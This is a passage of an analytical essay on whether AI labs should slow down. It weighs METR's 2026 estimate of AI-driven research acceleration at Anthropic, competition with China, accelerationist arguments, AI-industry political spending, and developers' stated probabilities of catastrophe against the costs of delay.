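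These figures suggest that if Anthropic shut down tomorrow, the direct delay would be a few months at most. The lead would pass to OpenAI or Google rather than to China. The fear of authoritarian AI therefore gives a single American company much less reason to keep going than it gives the United States as a whole. A company that cites this fear as a reason to continue has to argue that its own exit would weaken the American lead, or that its rivals would stop too.

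ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese developers would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American ones so closely, which means American work is saving them about seven months. Part of that saving comes from *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese labs can also reuse efficiency tricks that American labs have shown to work, buy the same training material more cheaply, read blog posts about promising methods, or benefit from spying.

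In the earlier example, counting only the gap would therefore have understated the effect of an American halt by about half. ChinaTalk's figure is one analyst's estimate of something nobody can observe, and it concerns a whole country. If a single American lab left, Chinese developers could still follow the others. But if ideas spread from American labs to Chinese ones, they very likely spread between labs in San Francisco too.

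### What METR found inside Anthropic

If progress came only from buying more chips, any company with enough money could replace a lab that left. A lab is harder to replace if its pace depends on what its researchers know and how they use their own models. The best evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a non-profit.

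METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, computing use, headcount and staff use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

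The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, Brinsa explains. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the scores underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

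Some acceleration looks likely. Most of the team gave "around twice" as their overall best guess, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

In explaining the acceleration, METR is confident only that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas with AI help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees put their own speed-up at about twelve times on average. METR is right to give these estimates little weight, because someone who writes code twelve times faster still has to wait for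 the training run to finish.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

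METR doesn't claim that AI is improving itself without people. Its figures cover well-specified tasks, and it is unsure how far the gains carry over to broader real-world work. It found no significant bottleneck to progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and it says it isn't confident about them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's caveats about bottlenecks at length.

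Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member who didn't work on the study, took the extrapolation further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection gives superintelligence within a year. That result depends mostly on the assumption of compounding, and the trend has sped up only once, about a year ago, which isn't enough to establish that it will keep speeding up.

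Anthropic has moved towards METR's view. In August its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but the private version called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

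### Can insiders speed it up, then?

METR's findings support developers' belief that they can speed up transformative AI. If most of the speed-up comes from how researchers use their own models, then the pace depends partly on decisions inside the lab, such as which experiments to hand over to AI, how soon to let a new model work on its successor, and what to publish. A handful of people make these choices, which depend on more than how much money the company has raised.

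Anthropic's reason for the redactions also suggests that it doesn't think its rivals already know the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that sharing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said the material was commercially sensitive, which would be reason enough for any firm to withhold it.

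Whether Anthropic has become harder to replace depends on how much its rivals have sped up too, and METR didn't study them. Suppose B again starts three "old months" behind A, where an old month is the progress a lab made in a month before the acceleration. If A doubles its speed and B doesn't, then after a year A has advanced 24 old months and B only 12, which leaves B 15 behind. If A stopped then, B would need 15 months to reach the same point, so A's exit would matter a great deal. But if both double their speed, the gap stays at three old months, and B would close it in six weeks.

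At the end of November, Amodei still described the American labs as a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic hasn't pulled ahead and that the others have sped up too. If so, each individual lab may be more replaceable than it was a year ago, while the labs' combined choices affect when transformative AI arrives more than ever.

### Would China carry on?

The usual objection to American labs slowing down together is that China wouldn't. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. That month the Associated Press reported Trump's vow never to "stifle" AI. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

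People who want a slowdown feel the same pressure. The heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence backed a joint statement that calls for "the option to buy time" and notes that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprints it in his newsletter.

"China won't pause" can mean that China is racing towards the same goal, that it would carry on if the United States slowed down, that it would then overtake the United States, or that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

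The Chinese government's 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is largely about using AI, and set a goal for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. That seems more like industrial policy than an attempt to reach superintelligence quickly. But some Chinese developers do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that it was his company's goal. None of this shows what the Chinese government would do if the United States slowed down, and both plans predate the acceleration that METR measured.

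ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead. Under the first of two policies it considers, the government limits labs' use of resources such as computing power or AI that automates research. Each further step in capability takes many times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a lab back less than one might expect. If a step takes ten times the computing power, for instance, a lab that gives up half its chips falls short by only about three tenths of a step. ChinaTalk expects this policy to use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it.

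Under the second policy, labs keep building but wait longer before release. If distillation and similar methods save Chinese labs six months, and American labs delay releasing their models by an extra six months, the Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The gap between American and Chinese labs stays roughly the same or widens. But this policy doesn't slow frontier capabilities, so it helps safety researchers less than the first would.

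In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) grants that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

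### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Two academic papers argue that racing to build superintelligence isn't in a country's interest, even if it cares only about itself. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a rival that sees itself losing would therefore have a strong reason to stop the leader before it finishes, which raises the risk of war. Hurrying also raises the risk that nobody can control the superintelligence. Even if the project succeeds, they argue, the winning government would hold enough power to endanger its own democracy.

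They conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*. Each would prefer that neither build superintelligence, and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, reliable ways to check on each other can be enough to stop the race.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would let a country dominate the losers completely, so they think winning is worth less than racers suppose. They also think racing is more dangerous than racers suppose, because it would increase catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. In their view, cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much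 less risk.

The papers disagree about how much winning is worth, which makes their combined argument stronger because it covers both cases. The loser may fight to prevent a decisive win, but can survive coming second if winning isn't decisive.

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that an agreement works only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Inspectors can look for huge data centres, but METR's study suggests that a growing part of progress comes from better research methods, which are much easier to hide. A country that kept the agreement while its rival cheated could face the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman describe.

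They also argue that a lead makes caution possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, while one only just ahead could not. On this view, the United States should hurry now so that it can slow down later. The argument is strongest for people who think the winner could probably control its AI, and who therefore worry mainly about which government wins. It is weaker for people who expect the winner to lose control, because they see little difference between a Chinese victory and an American one.

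The plan works only if speeding up widens the leader's lead and the leader then uses that lead. ChinaTalk's estimates cast doubt on the first condition. If American work has put Chinese developers about seven months ahead of where they would otherwise be, faster American progress also gives them more to follow, and the United States gains less ground than its own pace would suggest.

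## Why do some people want to speed AI up on principle?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to hurry so that it could slow down later. Accelerationists want AI development to speed up, or at least not slow down, whoever is ahead. They draw on physics, economics and ethics, and some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

### Effective accelerationism

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding a company that designs AI chips. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon, says he started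 e/acc to counter "doomer" and degrowth movements that he thought were making people distrust technology.

Verdon and his collaborators explain their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted in July 2022. They start from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). In their view, life does this by replicating, and intelligence does it by finding new resources. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whoever makes most use of them.

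The word "exponentially" seems to come from a result in statistical physics, the Crooks relation, which in simplified form is

*P*(forward) / *P*(reverse) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*)

where Δ*S* is the entropy that a process produces and *k* is a constant. The relation compares a process with the same process run backwards. An egg is vastly more likely to scramble than to unscramble. But the relation doesn't predict whether the cook will scramble the egg or boil it, and it doesn't make a civilisation that builds AI quickly more probable than one that builds it slowly. England's idea goes further than this, but it concerns particular kinds of driven system, and stretching it to cover economies is speculation.

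The moral step is even weaker. Verdon and his collaborators want people to follow the "will of the universe", but the fact that nature tends toward something isn't a reason to help it along. One reader made this objection beneath their post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

Their proposals are fairly modest compared with their argument from physics. They want governments to leave markets free to find uses for new technology, and they oppose regulation that limits what people can try. They also urge engineers to work on moving intelligence into non-biological forms and on reaching energy sources beyond Earth.

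### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Beff Jezos among its patron saints. Fortune (2023) quotes his belief that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation "spirals continuously upward". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reports that he also compared medicine with the Stone Age and said AI could save lives if people let it. In a passage that 404 Media reproduces, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder".

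If AI brings cures sooner, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved, and the number could be very large. But the manifesto includes only the deaths from delay, not those that moving too fast could cause. Medicine regulators face the same choice with every new drug. Some patients die waiting for a drug to be approved, and others live because a regulator held back a harmful one, as the American drug agency did with thalidomide in the early 1960s. Critics reasonably argue that these regulators are too slow, but they don't call them murderers for making this trade-off. The harm from delay also depends on what is delayed, since hospitals and biologists could keep using today's models while a lab put off training the next one.

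Andreessen also argues more broadly that technology is good on balance. The record supports him, since people live far longer and are far richer than they were two centuries ago. He is also right that caution can be deadly, and nuclear power is his best example. Public fear and heavy regulation held it back in many countries, which burned more coal instead, and coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do.

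But technology's good record is partly due to restrictions. Governments took lead out of petrol and banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and both technologies would have a much worse record today if they hadn't. People also survived those mistakes and could correct them. If AI could cause a disaster that leaves nobody able to correct it, the average record of past inventions is a poor guide. 404 Media objects that most critics of fast AI development like technology, so very few people hold the view Andreessen is arguing against.

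### Do rules favour the big firms?

In a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen argued that AI regulation would produce a cartel. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol sales on Sundays, and bootleggers supported the ban because it closed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks some AI executives are the bootleggers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, accusing it of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

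This economic argument is sound for rules that apply to everyone. If compliance costs $1 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue loses 10% of it, while a company with $10 billion loses 0.01%. Legislators can avoid much of this disparity by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only very well-funded companies can train on that scale.

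The big firms are also divided over regulation, contrary to what the argument predicts. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of stricter rules, while OpenAI's Brockman has paid for campaigns against them. Either at least one of the two is wrong about which policy is more profitable for incumbents, or profit isn't the whole reason for either. And an unregulated market wouldn't necessarily have many competitors, because the cost of chips already keeps nearly everyone from building frontier models.

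### Competition against central control

Verdon and his collaborators are most persuasive when they argue that regulators work from crude models of a very complicated system, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that if the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, everything beneath them fails too. They would rather have many independent attempts, because they think more variety means faster improvement. For support they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness that organisms inherit.

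The failures of central planning make some of this argument convincing. The same reasoning supports publishing models openly, because outsiders can then find flaws that a company missed or hid, and no single owner decides what everyone may use.

But Fisher's theorem assumes that the failures drop out and the rest carry on. If ninety restaurants out of a hundred close, the city probably ends up eating better, because a bad restaurant doesn't destroy the good ones when it fails. A badly controlled AI, or an open model that helps somebody make a pathogen, might destroy the good developers too. Every extra independent attempt then adds another chance of disaster, and nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. "Fitness" in a market also means selling well, and a product can sell well without being safe. So competition works well for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but whether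 it is safer for other AI depends on how far the damage from the worst developer can spread.

### Would AI successors be no loss?

Verdon and his collaborators write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they don't much care whether minds run on neurons or chips. Some of them, including Verdon, consider themselves post-humanists. They think intelligence must leave biology to spread to the stars, and that any earlier species able to fear its evolutionary successors would have prevented us from existing.

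Others hold gentler versions of this view. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. Larry Page holds a similar view, if Musk reported it accurately. Andreessen doesn't obviously share it, since he insists in his manifesto that the machines work for people.

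The argument works only if the successors have lives worth caring about. Verdon and his collaborators dismiss the worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, arguing that conscious ones would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this beyond the suggestion that consciousness appears once intelligence is complex enough. If an unconscious system could gather energy just as well, evolution would not favor the conscious one, and the future might contain a great deal of intelligence but no conscious beings.

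Even if that worry is groundless, people alive today would still lose something if the successors displaced them by force. A parent can be glad that their children will outlive them without agreeing to be killed by them. Moravec's image appeals because it suggests a gradual inheritance. Someone can welcome that inheritance and be comfortable with non-biological minds, yet still want AI to arrive slowly enough for people to choose it.

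### The overhang argument

A different argument for going early comes from people who take the danger seriously. It runs like this:

1. An AI system's abilities depend on how much computing power its developers use and on how well they use it.
2. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful each year, even if nobody trains larger models.
3. If AI research waits, unused computing power accumulates. This is the *overhang*.
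4. When research resumes, a developer can use all of it at once, so abilities jump.
5. A sudden jump leaves society and safety researchers less time to learn from weaker systems.
6. It is therefore safer to start early and advance steadily.

Suppose the available computing power doubles every year. A lab that trains a model every year uses 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units. A lab that stops after the first model and resumes in the fifth year goes straight from 1 to 16. Both end up with the same size of model, but the steady lab has had three intermediate models to study. If bad behaviour first appears in a mild form at 4 units, only the steady lab can see it before training the 16-unit model.

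In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff (a gradual rise from the first AGI to much more powerful systems). Shorter timelines seemed to him likely to make coordination easier, and to make a slow takeoff more likely because less spare computing power would have built up (a smaller "compute overhang"). But he also suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth in computing power used for new models, and that they would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

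A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip supply. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that this would make the transition to AGI more dangerous by Altman's own 2023 reasoning. If the danger is a large stock of chips, that reasoning supports building fewer of them.

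I think Lovely's objection mostly succeeds, though Altman has a partial defence. The overhang is the gap between the computing power that exists and the amount developers have learned to use, so chips that are used as soon as they are made don't add to it. But this defence holds only while research methods improve gradually. If somebody discovers a much more efficient way to train AI, every chip that exists by then can run it, so a larger stock of chips means a larger jump in AI capabilities. A larger stock would also make any later pause harder to manage.

 

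The argument's second step is also weaker than it was in 2023, because manufacturers now build the most advanced chips largely for AI. A long pause in training would reduce orders for those chips, so the stock would grow more slowly. A lab coming out of a pause could also avoid the jump at the fourth step by training at 2, 4 and 8 before it tried 16. It would skip those sizes mainly if it feared that a rival would.

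Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objects to OpenAI's promise to be cautious later. It compares OpenAI to an oil company that doesn't regret pumping oil, has no plan to stop, and expects to handle everything perfectly at some indefinite date. Such a company can always decide that the critical moment hasn't come yet.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI was fundamentally different from other technologies because it could become a new species of mind more capable than people. He also thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He called his alternative *d/acc*, where the "d" can stand for defensive,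 decentralised, democratic or differential.

D/acc means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include better ventilation and faster vaccines against pandemics, software that developers can prove free of certain bugs, and tools that help people judge what is true online. A society with strong defences can leave more people free to experiment, so d/acc keeps much of what Verdon likes about competition while reducing the damage the worst experiment can do.

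Buterin's strategy of speeding up defensive technology has two weaknesses. Many tools help attackers as well as defenders, since a model that finds security holes helps whoever runs it first. Defences also take time to install. A vaccine platform or a hospital's new software may need years, while a new model can spread in a day. Buterin seems to have recognised the second problem. In January 2025 he added that if stronger measures proved necessary, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, a very different position from Andreessen's.

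### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections), launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

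The network spent at least $54 million on the November 2026 midterms. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 had won and two were in uncalled races when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, says it spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 candidates it backed won.

Those win rates are not very informative, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's equivalent. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and ten of the 18 competitive ones, then advertised a success rate of about 92%. The side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November, according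 to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), though much of the money came from crypto.

Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when it spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, although Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham (NDTV Profit puts the figure at $4.1 million). Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules.

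Some donors had second thoughts. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift when OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The losses may partly reflect a strong election for Democrats, who won nearly everywhere. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost.

Political spending may be more effective at blocking laws than at electing lawmakers. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the network's allies can block a bill by keeping enough Republicans opposed to it.

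### Overriding state laws

The network's main goal is *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to bypass Congress with an executive order in December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one in May, after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued.

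The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand. The industry would then still face most of the variation between state laws that it wants to remove.

Industry's case for federal preemption of state AI laws rests on cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the group chose the assumptions. Its head, Matt Schruers, argues more convincingly that conflicting rules burden small firms most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as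 States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a reply from Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said three years of preemption would be "a lifetime in AI".

Fiefia sounds more like an early e/acc writer than the lobbyists do. Verdon and his collaborators praised variety and imagined many small states competing under different rules, which is hard to reconcile with a single rulebook imposed from Washington. Schruers could answer that a model sold nationwide has to satisfy every state, so the strictest state's rules end up applying everywhere and nobody learns much from letting states try different ones.

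### The refusals to slow down

Trump, Huang and Zuckerberg each had a different reason for not joining Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a model and seems to think companies can be careful individually. Trump's main reason was rivalry. In his December 2025 order, he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and said American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it.

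His administration's chip policy fits that reason badly, because a government that feared losing the race above all else would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips needed to compete. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

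Huang's reasons are closer to Andreessen's. In Paris in June 2025, he said that safe AI comes from working in the open, and mocked the idea of building it in a dark room and then telling everyone it was safe. On a podcast in January 2026, he complained that talk of doom was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer, and he questioned the motives of companies that ask governments for regulation. A slowdown would also hurt his chip sales. A verified agreement with China wouldn't address Huang's reasons, though it would remove most of Trump's stated reason for refusing to slow down.

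## How much risk of catastrophe do they accept?

Some of the most alarming estimates of *p(doom)*, the probability that AI ends in disaster, come from people who build AI, though Huang complains that talk of doom frightens investors away. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both put p(doom) at 10% may therefore disagree a great deal about the risk.

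### The numbers they have given

Amodei has given several estimates of the risk. In July 2023 he told Fortune that things would probably go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites a 2023 podcast in which his range was 10% to 25%. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on 17 September 2025, he said he hated the term and put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

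25% was already the top of his 2023 range, so this may not show growing alarm. "Go wrong" and "really, really badly" could both mean something short of extinction, and he gave no date for either.

Musk has put the risk that AI destroys the world as high as 20%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave no figure but conceded that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", which doesn't indicate how likely he thought it was. In May of that year he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures don't show how high they thought the risk was, since someone who put it at 1% could sign as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

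The most precise estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making its goals match people's).

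Although Hubinger named both an outcome and a deadline, ten years from his post (2036), the press misreported the deadline. A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed it to "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave it as 2030. It was Coxon who spoke of the end of the decade, and he gave no probability.

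Shendruk mainly objects that these figures sound scientific but aren't based on data. She is right that there are no past cases of superintelligence to base them on. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But people can still act on a badly founded belief, so the numbers matter here even if they are poor forecasts.

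Public statements about risk may also be insincere. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares. Coxon says instead that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express more fear in private. He had left the company when he said this, but he didn't name any of the executives.

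### What researchers and the public think

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. Amodei, Musk and Hubinger are more pessimistic than the typical researcher was in 2023, so they can't be going ahead because they think AI is less dangerous than their peers do.

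Forecasters' estimates of the risk depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.4%. The institute asked about the smaller catastrophe again in late spring 2026. Bloomberg judged from the evidence, in an article that Insider.gr reprinted in Greek, that AI probably won't kill us all, but that the odds that it will are worryingly high.

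The institute also asks the general public for numerical forecasts, but pollsters more often ask people what they want. Häggström cites some of these polls as a sign that a silent majority, at least in the West, would like to slow the race to superintelligence. These polls don't measure how much risk the public perceives, because people might want to slow down over a 1% chance of extinction, or because they worry about jobs.

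### Building at 10%

A developer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% is estimating the danger from everyone's AI. Whether they should keep building depends, as it did for the founders, on whether their own company raises or lowers that risk. No developer quoted above has said what the risk would be without their company, so their estimates alone can't show whether they are behaving consistently.

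Häggström rules out ignorance as an explanation for AI developers' conduct, since they have discussed the danger for years. Besides the replaceability argument and distrust of rivals, he suggests market incentives and a macho confidence in solving the safety problem in time. Such confidence could let someone who considers AI dangerous build it with a clear conscience. They might think, for example, that AI in general carries a 10% risk of catastrophe but that their own lab's AI carries 3%.

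Pichai argues that the higher the risk of catastrophe gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent it. This requires people to see the danger early enough to act, and rallying might well mean stopping companies like Google.

Amodei and others also think of delay in terms of the people who die waiting for AI's benefits. Amodei says his father's death fuels his urgency about AI (Fortune, 2025).

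### What a year's delay costs

About 62 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would have saved all of them. A year's delay then costs 62 million lives. It also gives safety researchers another year, and each percentage point they take off the chance of killing everyone saves 82 million lives on average. For people now alive, the delay pays only if it cuts that chance by more than

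62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points

(The exact figure is a little lower, about 0.69 points if the risk starts at 10%, because a tenth of the 62 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

In this calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile only if safety work during that year cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.76 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, that means removing about a thirteenth of it, which doesn't seem a lot to ask. Someone who puts it at 0.5% should never wait a year, because the whole risk is smaller than the required cut. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI amounts to murder is therefore at least coherent for people who think the risk is tiny, but it is much harder to defend with Amodei's numbers.

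The same calculation applies to shorter delays. If Anthropic's six-week delay held up every cure by six weeks, about 7 million more people would die, and the delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points to make up for those deaths. The actual number of deaths is probably far smaller, because other labs carried on.

The threshold moves a lot when one assumption changes:

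| Assumption changed | A year's delay pays if it cuts the risk by more than |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 points |
| AI could prevent only a quarter of deaths | 0.19 points |
| Count years of life, with normal lifespans | about 0.28 points |
| Count years of life, if AI lets everyone live 1,400 years | 0.76 points |
| Count 10^16 future people | 0.0000006 points |

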